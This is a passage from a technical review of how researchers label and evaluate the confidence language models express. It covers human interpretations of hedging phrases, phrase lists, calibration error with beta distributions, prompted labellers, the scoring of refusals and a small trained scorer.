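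Because the confidence labels cluster at a few values, an application has few cut-offs to choose from when rejecting uncertain classifications. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that rejecting the 23.6% of classifications with the lowest stated confidence from Qwen3-32B left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and left an accuracy of 98.7%.

Dai and Wang point out that when the stated numbers take only a few values, most bins end up sparse or empty, which makes the ECE estimate unreliable. Researchers can instead report the accuracy at each stated number and how often that number occurs. In Dai and Wang's tests, correct answers still tended to have higher numbers than incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88.

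Merdjanovska and colleagues obtain finer values by averaging over the digits the model might have produced, weighted by their probabilities. If the model writes 95% but gave the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and was sure of the 5, the result is 93%. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630. A labeller can't do this from the text alone, because the calculation requires the writing model's token probabilities. The result also isn't expressed confidence, since the reader sees only "95%".

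A number is not necessarily a better sign of doubt than a hedge. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number.

### Whether readers take the percentage at face value

Labeling a claim 0.75 because it says "75% confident" assumes that the reader believes the number. Band and colleagues told their crowdworkers to interpret the paragraphs literally, so their results can't show whether people would do so without being told to.

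Other evidence is indirect. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. People evidently used the scores, but they could have simply trusted high scores more than low ones, without taking any score literally. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people found numerical confidence hard to interpret and act on.

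*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* suggests that readers can overlook numerical uncertainty altogether. In an experiment, people read official-style statistics and rated how uncertain a figure seemed. When the message concerned uncertainty about the present, a numerical statement of it scored 3.70, almost the same as the control message at 3.72, while a verbal statement scored 4.54. If the result carries over to a chatbot's confidence in a claim, which is a different kind of uncertainty, a labeller that always prefers the number to a conflicting hedge will sometimes disagree with human readers. To test this directly, researchers could show people a claim with "75% confident" and ask how likely they think it is to be true.

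## What people take hedging phrases to mean

To score a hedge such as "probably", a labeller needs to know what people mean by it. Researchers have studied this since the 1960s, usually by showing people a phrase and asking for a percentage. A phrase list is a table that pairs hedges with the probabilities people assign to them. Researchers use these lists to check a labeller's scores, and sometimes to produce the scores.

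### A survey and a meta-analysis

Much of the work on language models relies on two sources, one of which is *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. He asked his social media contacts about 17 phrases from an earlier study of NATO officers. The 123 respondents, mostly undergraduates, gave 2,091 answers. An example of such a question comes from a smaller student dataset from the same university, the *Perception of Probability Words Dataset*, in which students read that it is "almost certain it will rain tomorrow" and gave the probability of rain.

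The other source is a meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, with 11 to 683 participants each. It averaged the answers for each of the 35 expressions that at least four studies covered. About half the studies presented the phrases in a neutral context and a third in a medical one. Most participants were students, and only one study asked patients.

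| Phrase in the survey | Median answer | Middle half of the answers | Range based on the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% | – |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% | 80–90% (for "very likely") |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% | – |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% | – |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% | 55–70% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | – |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% | 20–30% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–5% | 10–20% (for "almost impossible") |

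The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, so it shows how much people differ. The last column, which doesn't show this, comes from Eikema and colleagues. They used the meta-analysis to divide the scale from 0 to 1 into nine ranges, with one hedge each, so that they could train models to choose a hedge.

The two sources give fairly similar values for "likely" and "unlikely" but differ at the ends of the scale. In the meta-analysis, "impossible" averages 7.24% and "definite" 94.79%. One reason may be that nobody can answer below 0% or above 100%, so any misreading pulls the average towards the middle. A median is much less sensitive to such misreadings.

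Phrase lists can therefore disagree even when they draw on the same studies. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists "definite" at 0.99, although Vogel and colleagues' estimates were among its inputs. To build the list, the researchers averaged means, midpoints of ranges and rescaled ratings from several studies, and gave some studies more weight for their "prominence". Another team could choose differently at each step and get a different list.

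Both sources also omit everyday hedges such as "I think" and "I'm not sure". The closest phrase in the survey is "we believe", which the NATO study used to introduce intelligence judgements, such as a forecast of a Soviet invasion. Neither source can therefore be used to check a labeller's score for "I think", such as the 0.8 in Yona and colleagues' prompt.

### How much people disagree

The typical reading of "likely" has hardly changed in half a century. Its mean was 72% in a 1967 study, and its median was 70% in the 2019 survey. The spread of answers varies much more between studies. The middle half of the answers covered 10 percentage points in the 2019 survey but 30 points, from 55% to 85%, in a 1982 study. Vogel and colleagues cite a third study in which individual answers ranged from 50% to 95%.

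"Possible" is harder still to represent with one number. The statisticians Mosteller and Youtz synthesized 20 studies, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses their synthesis as its human benchmark. In that synthesis, some people placed "possible" near zero and others near 50%, giving a mean of about 37%. A label of 0.37 would describe neither group well.

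The largest open dataset, Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, comes from an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. They gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases and said which of two phrases conveys a higher probability. Before analysing the percentages, Kucharski removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, to catch mistakes such as reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". In an accompanying article, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, he reports that "realistic possibility" had the most varied answers. British intelligence officially defines it as a 40–50% chance.

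Some of this variation is carelessness. When the quiz showed people the same pair of phrases twice, they sometimes reversed their choice. But Vogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which each person used these phrases consistently, though differently from other people. This matters for calibration because consistent differences don't cancel out for a particular reader. If a well-calibrated text uses "likely" for probabilities above 55%, someone who always reads the word as 55% will underestimate the probability every time.

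People also prefer round numbers. In the Illinois survey, 85.8% of the answers ended in 0 or 5, and in Kucharski's quiz more than half were multiples of 10. A phrase list that distinguishes 0.70 from 0.72 is more precise than the answers it is based on.

### Base rates and severity

How people interpret a hedging phrase can depend on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments on this effect. Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. Later experiments controlled for how common the events were and found that people also took phrases to mean higher probabilities when the consequences were more severe.

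The effect of base rates makes sense if readers combine the phrase with what they already know. If "likely" moves a reader from even odds to 70% (odds of 7 to 3), then by Bayes' rule the same evidence about an event with a 10% base rate would give odds of 7 to 27, or about 21%. This is an extreme case, because it assumes the phrase carries the same weight as evidence for any event. A reader who thinks the writer has already allowed for the base rate would stay close to 70%.

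The severity of an outcome may affect how people read a hedge, because speakers soften bad news. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, point out that verbal probabilities can express uncertainty in a face-saving way. A patient who suspects a doctor of being tactful has a reason to take "possible" to mean a higher probability than it usually does.

Both effects pose a problem for the definition of expressed confidence, under which labels should not depend on background knowledge about the claim. "Likely" should therefore get the same label whether it describes a common cold or a rare cancer. Human readers may interpret the two uses differently, so a labeller that imitated them perfectly could break this rule.

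One way to get human data that fit the definition is to use claims people have no prior opinion about. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) wrote 60 such statements, for example that somebody's boss has two pets. They combined these with 14 phrases in sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that...", and 94 people rated how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Each person rated every phrase twice, giving 188 ratings per phrase. The results are a good benchmark for what the phrases mean on their own, but they are less informative about how people read a medical answer, where readers have opinions and the consequences matter. The question also differs slightly from the one in the definition, because people rated what Maria believes, while a label stands for the probability that the claim is true.

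### Country, language and negative wording

Among English speakers, nationality seems to matter little. Kucharski estimates that Americans gave percentages 1.03 times as high as British participants for the same phrase, so a British answer of 70% would correspond to an American answer of about 72%. Two typical individuals differ by far more. The estimated difference between two age groups is similarly small, with people aged 55 to 64 giving percentages 0.97 times as high as those aged 35 to 44.

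Differences between more distant countries can be larger. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian participants, who ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. A phrase list from Illinois undergraduates may put hedges in the right order for readers elsewhere but give them the wrong numbers.

People don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, whose probabilities would add up to 100%. In the human data that Petridis and colleagues use, the two add up to 85%, and "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84%. The survey medians show the same pattern, with totals of 90% and 80%.

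A splitter cannot freely rewrite a negative hedge, because doing so can change the probability assigned to the claim. By the survey medians, "It is unlikely that the gene is HEXA" means a 0.2 probability that the gene is HEXA and a 0.8 probability that it is another gene. If the splitter rewrites this as "It is likely that the gene is not HEXA", the probability that it is another gene drops to 0.7.

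### Official scales

Organisations have tried to standardise the meanings of these phrases. In 1964 Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, proposed a scale on which "probable" means 63–87%. His scale put "unlikely" at 40–60%, with phrases for roughly even chances, whereas the median in the Illinois survey is 20%. A later study asked 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale what such phrases meant to them, and their answers did not follow it.

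Newer evidence also suggests that a scale works poorly unless the numbers appear beside the words. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people, whose interpretations agreed better with an official scale when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Developers could train a writing model to follow a scale, and a labeller that knew the scale could recover the intended probability. But if readers see only the words, that probability may not match their interpretation.

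### Distributions in place of single values

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities because one person may use a phrase for a range of probabilities, such as 80–100%, and different people may interpret it differently.

They use beta distributions, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They choose the parameters so that the curve has the same mean $m$ and variance $v$ as the survey answers:

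$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad v = \frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The answers for two phrases can both average 0.7 but differ in spread. With a standard deviation of 0.1, $\alpha + \beta = 20$ and the curve is Beta(14, 6). With a standard deviation of 0.2, the curve is roughly Beta(3, 1.3), which is much flatter. A list with one number per phrase would give both phrases 0.7. Wang and colleagues fitted such curves to the answers from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey and to those of 142 radiologists, who had rated phrases from medical reports.

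The expected calibration error (ECE) then needs a small change. Instead of putting each claim in one bin, the calculation spreads it over all the bins. Let $w_{nm}$ be the share of claim $n$'s distribution that lies in bin $m$, let $s_{nm}$ be the average value of that share, and let $y_n$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The accuracy and confidence of bin $m$ are

$$\mathrm{acc}_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\, y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}, \qquad \mathrm{conf}_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\, s_{nm}}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

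The ECE is again the weighted average of the gaps between them, with each bin weighted by the average of $w_{nm}$ over all claims. If every distribution is a spike at a single value, this gives the ordinary ECE.

Suppose a text makes 100 claims with "maybe", and 50 are true. With a label of 0.5 for each claim, the ECE is 0. Wang and colleagues suggest Beta(2, 2) for "maybe", a symmetrical hump centred on 0.5. With two bins, the calculation goes as follows:

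1. Half of each claim's distribution lies between 0 and 0.5, where its average is 0.3125. The other half lies between 0.5 and 1, where its average is 0.6875.
2. Every claim contributes equally to both bins, so the accuracy is 0.5 in each.
3. The gap is 0.1875 in both bins, which gives an ECE of about 0.19.

If the text had used "about even" instead, the ECE would be close to 0 by either method, because the middle half of the survey answers were all exactly 50%. Using the distributions distinguishes two phrases that would both be labeled 0.5.

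Whether an ECE of 0.19 is fair for "maybe" depends on where the spread in its meaning comes from. If some readers take it to mean 30% and others 70%, both groups are wrong about how often these claims are true, and the ECE is their average error. If each reader takes it to mean "somewhere between 30% and 70%", the text has misled nobody, and the penalty seems unfair. Surveys that ask for a single number per phrase record only the differences between people, so curves fitted to their answers support the first interpretation.

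Beta distributions also can't represent every phrase. They can have a single peak, or peaks at both 0% and 100%, but not one peak near 0% and another near 50%. Mosteller and Youtz found that answers for "possible" clustered in those two places. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the survey answers themselves as the distribution.

### The error that no labeller can remove

Because people disagree about what a hedge means, any single label for it has a minimum average error. In the Illinois survey, at least a quarter of the answers for "unlikely" were 10% or lower, and at least a quarter were 30% or higher. For any label, the distances to one answer from each group add up to at least 20 points, so the average error is at least 10 points over these two quarters of the respondents and at least 5 points over all respondents. The median answer, 20%, gives the smallest average error,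 but it is still at least 10 points away from half of the answers.

This disagreement among people also limits how high a labeller can score for agreeing with them. Belem and colleagues score a model's answer by the share of people who gave the same answer, with answers in steps of 5 percentage points. The score for a phrase therefore can't exceed the share of people who gave the most common answer. If the most common answer for "unlikely" is 20%, and 30% of people chose it, a perfect labeller scores 0.3. Belem and colleagues also score individual people this way, and those scores are a fairer standard for a labeller than 1.

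## Prompting a language model to score hedging phrases

Even the meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues covers only 35 expressions. Language models use far more, and they combine expressions, as in "I'm fairly sure, though I could be wrong". A labeller therefore often has to score a phrase that no survey has included. Researchers usually ask a large language model for the score, relying on what it learned about English in training. Some give the model a short phrase list or a few scored examples, and others give it only an instruction.

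### A list of ten phrases

In the biography test by Band and colleagues, Claude 2 gives every claim a probability. If the text states a clear number, Claude copies it. For hedges, the prompt contains the list below, and Claude may generalise from it to other phrases.

| Probability | Phrases with this value |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Almost certain |
| 0.75 | Likely, probable |
| 0.65 | Good chance |
| 0.5 | Tossup |
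| 0.3 | Possible |
| 0.15 | Unlikely |
| 0.1 | Doubtful, improbable |
| 0.05 | Almost impossible |

The values come from a 1990 book chapter by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten. Band and colleagues list them in an appendix without explaining how he arrived at them. In experiments published in 1986, Wallsten and his colleagues displayed probabilities as areas on spinners and asked participants which of two probabilities a word such as "doubtful" described better, and by how much. From these comparisons they derived a curve for each word, high at the probabilities the word fits well and low at those it fits badly. They did not usually ask people for a percentage. If the ten values come from such curves, each one summarises a range of probabilities.

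Some values in the Wallsten list differ from other human data. "Unlikely" is 5 points below its median in the Illinois survey, and "likely" is 5 points above. "Possible" is 0.3 in the list but averages about 0.37 in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. Eikema and colleagues train their models to use "possible" for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.55. A labeller using the Wallsten list would give 0.3 to a claim to which one of those models assigns a probability of 0.48, and the model would look underconfident.

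### Scoring "fairly certain"

The biography of Griselda Blanco by Band and colleagues' model contains the phrase "fairly certain", which isn't on the list. Claude returns only a number, so nobody can see how it gets there, but a careful reader with the same list could proceed like this:

1. The closest entry is "almost certain", at 0.95.
2. "Fairly" weakens "certain" more than "almost" does, so the label should be below 0.95.
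3. "Fairly certain" sounds stronger than "probable", so the label should be above 0.75.
4. Nothing on the list lies between these two entries, so the midpoint, 0.85, is a reasonable choice.

The list gives the two limits. The reader orders the phrases and chooses a point between the limits from their own sense of English, and 0.8 or 0.9 would fit the list equally well.

The list is even less helpful for other phrases. "I am certain that" belongs somewhere between 0.95 and 1, but the list has no entry at the top to confirm it. "I believe" doesn't share a word with any entry, so the labeller has to decide which one it resembles. The label is 0.65 if the labeller chooses "good chance" and 0.75 if they choose "likely". "Uncertain whether" could mean a tossup or something lower.

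All of these phrases come from the biographies the list was meant for. Band and colleagues' model rarely seems to write "improbable" or "doubtful". It more often writes statements about itself, such as "I believe", while Wallsten's phrases describe the event, so the labeller mainly has to generalise when scoring text like this.

### Scored examples

Yona and colleagues prompt Gemini Ultra to score how confidently each claim is stated, from 0 to 1, without a phrase list. The prompt includes four worked examples. They instruct the model to judge by the answer alone and to pay special attention to hedges.

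The examples all use the question about *Criminal Minds*, so the labeller can compare wordings without a change of topic. "I think" has a score of 0.8, which seems to be the researchers' own choice, and "fairly certain" presumably belongs at or above that. The labeller has to score almost every other phrase without a reference point.

Yona and colleagues also tried asking the labeller "Is this statement decisive?" and using the probability of a yes as the score. This worked less well. One likely reason is that the probability measures the labeller's confidence in its answer. For "It probably took four years", a labeller could assign a high probability to "no" and so return a score near 0, although the sentence expresses a confidence of about 0.7. The method also requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

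Liu and colleagues kept the scale from 0 to 1 and the use of examples, but adapted the wording of their scoring prompt from Ghafouri and colleagues, who had people rate how assertive texts sound. They tested seven Gemini and GPT models with variants of the instructions and examples from both earlier prompts. The combination whose scores agreed best with human ratings used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they kept that one.

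Human ratings can therefore improve a prompt without appearing in it. Using them to select a prompt tests it on whole texts as well as single phrases, whereas a list can only specify values for phrases in isolation. But the labeller then has no rated values to look up, and a new labelling model would need new tests.

### Direct prompts from 0 to 100

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of hedged answers to test how well different scoring methods match human judgement. For one method, they prompted several GPT models to score each answer directly from 0 to 100.

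The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* adds human data to this approach. It gives the labeller a single sentence, without the question, and a set of linguistic cues with the mean and standard deviation of human ratings for each, taken from Tao and colleagues. The labeller again scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and must not use prior knowledge of the subject.

If "fairly certain" were among the cues with a mean of, say, 82, the labeller could return 82. Otherwise, it would have to place the phrase between other cues, as Claude does. The standard deviation shows how much people disagreed, but its purpose is less clear, because each run produces only one number and the prompt doesn't explain how the disagreement should affect that number.

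The standard deviations may also be too small. Tao and colleagues removed ratings that lay more than one standard deviation from the mean of their most reliable annotators. For ratings that follow a bell curve, this cut reduces the standard deviation by almost half. If the figures in the prompt come from the filtered ratings, they understate how much people disagreed.

Three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each score a sentence three times. The researchers fit a beta distribution to the nine scores and treat it as the range of ways readers might interpret the sentence. But the spread measures how much the scores vary between models and between runs. It matches the spread among human readers only if the models disagree where people do.

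The same prompt can produce a phrase list for hedges that nobody has surveyed:

1. Language models suggest hedges, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt".
2. Another model writes 20 sentences for each hedge, based on statements that nobody can check, such as "The neighbour is home".
3. The three labellers score each sentence three times, which gives up to 180 scores per hedge.
4. A beta distribution fitted to these scores becomes the entry for the hedge.

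This is a survey with models as the participants. The statements can't be checked, so the labellers' knowledge should have little influence on the scores. Belem and colleagues used such statements with people for the same reason. A list like this gives a phrase the same value every time, but it reproduces any misreading that the three models share.

The five designs compare as follows:

| Design | Labeller | Input | Guidance on phrases | Scale |
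|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Claude 2 | Claims from a biography | Ten phrases with probabilities | 0 to 1 |
| Yona and colleagues | Gemini Ultra | A question and an answer | Four worked examples | 0 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claims from a response | Examples, selected with human ratings | 0 to 1 |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT models | One answer | A direct request for a score | 0 to 100 |
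| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Three open models | One sentence | Cues with human means and standard deviations | 0 to 100 |

### Probability or tone

The prompts also differ in what the labeller judges. Yona and colleagues ask how likely a claim is to be true. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses a prompt about the confidence expressed in a sentence's tone, which mentions "overall assertiveness". For most sentences the two questions have the same answer, since a word like "probably" both lowers the probability and softens the tone.

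A confident denial, such as "It is almost impossible that the bridge opened in 1927," can be scored in two ways. The firm tone suggests a score near 100, while the low probability that the bridge opened in 1927 suggests a score near 0. The high score fits if the recorded claim is the whole sentence, and the low score fits if it is only the part after "that". Pairing either claim with the other's score would turn a correct denial into a confident error.

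A phrase list can prevent this mistake. Listing "almost impossible" at 0.05 makes it clear that the labeller should score the probability of the event rather than the speaker's tone. This may be more useful than the exact value, because reversing the direction changes the score by 0.9 here, while two reasonable lists would differ by perhaps 0.1.

### Refusals

The difference between probability and tone also helps explain why researchers disagree about refusals, such as "I don't know how long the bridge is." This sentence has a firm tone but contains no answer to score for probability.

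Yona and colleagues' prompt returns an empty claim with a score of 1.0 for a refusal, whereas Tao and colleagues told their annotators to score refusals 0. Some gave 100 instead, which the researchers treated as a failure to follow instructions, but those annotators may have been rating how firmly the text declines to answer. The researchers counted only annotators who consistently gave 0 as reliable, and used their ratings to set the limits for everyone else's.

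Under the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, abstentions and random guesses should score towards 0, but a firm statement that there isn't enough information should score towards 100. The exception makes sense because one of the test sets, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so "The passage does not give the length" can be the correct response. But a labeller has to distinguish that sentence from "I can't tell how long it is from this passage", even though a reader learns much the same from both.

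Suppose a writing model gives two responses. One is "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937", which is true and unhedged. The other is "I don't know how long its main span is." The treatment of the refusal changes the results for the pair:

| Treatment of the refusal | Average label | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled 1.0 and counted as wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled 0 and counted as wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
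| Left out | 1.0 | 0 |

In their question test, Band and colleagues penalise refusals as in the top row. Yona and colleagues exclude refusals. Tao and colleagues exclude them from the ECE but label them 0 for AUROC.

Refusals are common enough that the way they are scored can change the results. In Yona and colleagues' experiments, models refused 1% of questions with an ordinary prompt and 10% with a prompt that asked them to express uncertainty. Suppose the remaining answers had an average confidence label of 1.0 with the ordinary prompt and 0.9 with the other. If refusals count as 1.0, the uncertainty prompt lowers average confidence from 1.0 to 0.91. If they count as 0, average confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.81, a drop twice as large.

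The convention can also distort comparisons between labellers. With GPT-5, Tao and colleagues' direct prompt had a mean squared error of 183 against their human ratings, compared with 278 for Yona and colleagues' prompt. Their test set has 1,622 expressions, of which 11 are in the category "completely uncertain", where ratings should be close to 0. If Yona and colleagues' prompt gave all 11 a score of 1.0, or 100 on this scale, each would have a squared error of about 10,000. Together they would add about 68 to the mean:

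$$\frac{11 \times 10{,}000}{1{,}622} \approx 68$$

That would account for most of the gap of 95 between the two prompts, and it would have nothing to do with how well either prompt scores hedges.

Giving refusals a confidence score of 0 can make a model's wording look more informative than it is. If a model answers 80 questions without hedging, gets 60 right and refuses another 20, its wording doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so its AUROC on the 80 answers is 0.5. Counting the refusals as wrong answers with a confidence of 0 raises the AUROC to 0.75. Tao and colleagues argue that refusing is a form of discrimination, which is reasonable if the aim is to assess the whole system, but the increase doesn't reflect how informative the model's hedges are.

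When labeling expressed confidence, it seems best to leave out refusals and report how often they occur. A label of 0 would mean that the writer presents some answer as certainly false, which "I don't know" does not do. However, if refusals are left out, a model could improve its calibration by refusing every hard question. Band and colleagues' penalty prevents this, but publishing the refusal rate would also expose it, while keeping the labels tied to claims in the text. A statement like "The passage does not give the length" should stay in the data, because it is a checkable claim stated without hedging.

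### Unhedged answers

Researchers agree more about unhedged claims, which most label 1.0. Band and colleagues set every confidence to 1, without using a labeller, for models they had neither prompted nor trained to express confidence. The ECE for these models is then 1 minus the accuracy.

They defend this with a correlation of 0.993 between the fixed value of 1 and crowdworkers' readings of one such model's paragraphs. A correlation with a constant is undefined, so the figure must measure agreement in some other way. Presumably the crowdworkers gave nearly every paragraph full confidence, as people told to interpret a text literally would.

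This convention largely determines how unhedged models compare with hedged ones. In the biography test, GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt was right on 71.8% of its claims and had an ECE of 0.282. Band and colleagues' best model was right on only 46.8% but had a slightly better ECE of 0.266. If readers took flat statements to mean 90% confidence, GPT-4's ECE would be 0.18. The other model's ECE could also fall, depending on how many of its claims are unhedged, so either model could rank ahead.

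Labelling models may not follow a prompt's rule for scoring unhedged answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instructs them to score short, decisive answers towards 100. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the writing models were told to return only the letter of their answer. A single letter has no hedge, yet the average label was 0.78. Some responses may have contained more than a letter, but the small labelling models often seem to have scored unhedged answers well below the maximum.

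That would make the writing models look less overconfident than they are under the stated rule. A simple check is to include some unhedged sentences in every batch and see whether the labeller scores them 1.0. The examples in Yona and colleagues' prompt don't include such a sentence either, so adding one would be an easy improvement.

### What a phrase list adds

None of these papers reports the effect of removing only the phrase list from the scoring prompt. Band and colleagues used prompts with and without a list, but on different texts. The prompt for their question test had no list because most of the confidence statements in that test were numbers, and they found Claude's estimates for the occasional hedge reasonable without one. Their comparison with crowdworkers also used the question test, so it doesn't show how well the labeller performs with the list.

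*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* removes or replaces a component in several experiments, but none of them removes the human cues from the scoring prompt. In the closest experiment, a model rewrote answers to express a given level of confidence, with or without suggested hedges from the list that the three labellers had produced. With the suggestions, the labellers' scores for the new answers followed the intended levels much more closely. But the same labellers produced the list and judged the result, so the experiment shows only that the list matches their own reading of the hedges.

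The check against human ratings has a similar weakness, because the cues in the prompt come from the same dataset as the ratings. Good agreement could mean that the labellers score hedges as people do, or that they copied the values they were given.

A list probably adds little to a strong model's knowledge of common words, since the model has read many uses of "likely" and perhaps the surveys as well. The list is more useful for setting conventions about whether a phrase counts for or against a claim and which number goes with a familiar word. It also makes labels easier to reproduce, because researchers can publish the list and reuse it when a provider withdraws the labelling model. They can also replace it, for instance with values from radiologists for medical reports. A list without first-person hedges is little help with phrases like "I believe".

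A small experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could have one model label the same claims three times: with the list, without it, and with a false list that puts "likely" at 0.6. If the false list lowers the label only for "likely", the model is just looking up values. If it also lowers the label for "quite likely" and "fairly certain", the model is generalising from the list. Human ratings of those two phrases would then show whether the true list brings the model's labels closer to what people understand.

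## Training a scorer on human ratings

Researchers can use a small trained model, called a scorer, as the labeller instead of a prompted language model. They collect human ratings of whole hedged sentences and train the scorer to predict each sentence's numerical rating. The scorer learns from the ratings what "probably" means and how "I think" and "might" combine, so nobody has to specify either. It also learns any peculiarities of the ratings and of the sentences people rated.

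### From 40,000 sentences to 1,622

Tao and colleagues built both a scorer and the dataset to test it:

1. They took 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and gave each one with its correct answer to GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model expressed the answer in ten sentences at each of five levels of confidence, for a total of 40,000 sentences.
2. They drew 10,000 of these sentences at random.
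3. Crowdworkers rated how confident each sentence sounded on a slider from 0 to 100. Five people rated each sentence, which gave 50,000 ratings. Every survey contained five sentences that PhD students had already rated, and the researchers rejected workers who strayed too far from the students.
4. The researchers picked out workers who had consistently followed the instruction to rate refusals 0. For each level, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of these workers' ratings, then discarded every rating from any worker that lay more than one standard deviation from the mean. This left 12,762 ratings.
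5. The 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings became the test set, with the average rating as the human score.

The test set contains very different numbers of sentences from the five levels:

| Intended confidence | Typical wording | Test sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Flat statements, "exactly" | 64 | 4% |
| Moderate | "likely", "I'm pretty sure" | 988 | 61% |
| Low | "I think", "I'd guess" | 428 | 26% |
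| Lowest | "maybe", "I'm not certain, but" | 131 | 8% |
| Complete uncertainty | "I don't know" | 11 | 1% |

Each level should have started with about 2,000 sentences, so roughly half of the moderate sentences remained after filtering, but only 3% of the high-confidence ones. If the ratings of a sentence are independent, the filter must have kept about half of the ratings for moderate sentences, about 16% for high-confidence sentences and about 9% for refusals. The human scores for high-confidence sentences and refusals therefore come from a small minority of the original ratings.

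Some of the remaining scores are also surprising. The benchmark example "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" has no hedge, and most researchers would label it 1.0, but its five ratings run from 70 to 85 and average 78. Another example, "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance," reads like a refusal but averages 35.

### A small model with one output

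The scorer uses DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that analyses text but doesn't write it. DistilRoBERTa converts a sentence into a list of numbers, $h$. A final layer takes a weighted sum of these and passes it through a sigmoid function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. On the scale from 0 to 100, the score is

$$s = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A weighted sum (including $b$) of 0 gives a score of 50, a sum of 1 gives 73, and a sum of 3 gives 95.

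Tao and colleagues trained two versions of the scorer, one of them on human ratings of sentences left out of the test set because they had only one or two valid ratings. The test sentences account for at least 4,866 of the 12,762 valid ratings, which leaves at most 7,896 for training this version.

The other version was trained without human ratings. It learned to predict the level of confidence requested from the writing model, coded as 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0. These codes are crude because GPT-5 and the other writing models produced their own wording for each level. One of them used "I think he was probably 20" for the low level, coded as 50, although the median for "probably" in the Illinois survey was 70%.

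### Error, cost and speed

Tao and colleagues compared their scorer with prompted GPT models on the 1,622 test sentences and reported the mean squared error. The square root of that number is a typical error in points on the 100-point scale, and it gives large errors more weight than a plain average would.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (points) | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
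| Scorer trained on human ratings | 50.68 | 7.1 | near 0 | 1.32 s |
| Scorer trained on intended levels | 85.19 | 9.2 | near 0 | 1.32 s |
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 183.23 | 13.5 | $0.53 | 678 s |
| GPT-5-mini, direct prompt | 191.92 | 13.9 | $0.11 | 578 s |
| GPT-5, Yona and colleagues' prompt | 278.39 | 16.7 | $3.12 | 638 s |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct prompt | 351.64 | 18.8 | $0.05 | 654 s |
| GPT-5-mini, Yona and colleagues' prompt | 385.40 | 19.6 | $0.67 | 551 s |

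The costs and times are estimates for scoring a model's answers to SimpleQA. For a single evaluation, the trained scorer saves about 50 cents and 11 minutes compared with GPT-5 and the direct prompt, which hardly matters. The savings become important when a system scores text constantly, for example while training a writing model to hedge better.

### Three advantages for the trained scorer

The test favours the trained scorer in several ways, the most important of which is probably the filter in step 4. The filter brings the human scores closer to the mean for each level, so a scorer that only recognised a sentence's level and returned that level's mean would never be off by more than one standard deviation.

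Suppose the ratings within each level followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The ratings that passed the filter would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and averages of three ratings would have one of 5 to 8 points, depending on how much of the variation was noise. A scorer that used only the levels would have a typical error in that range. The best trained scorer has an error of 7.1, so it could have achieved this without distinguishing between hedges from the same level.

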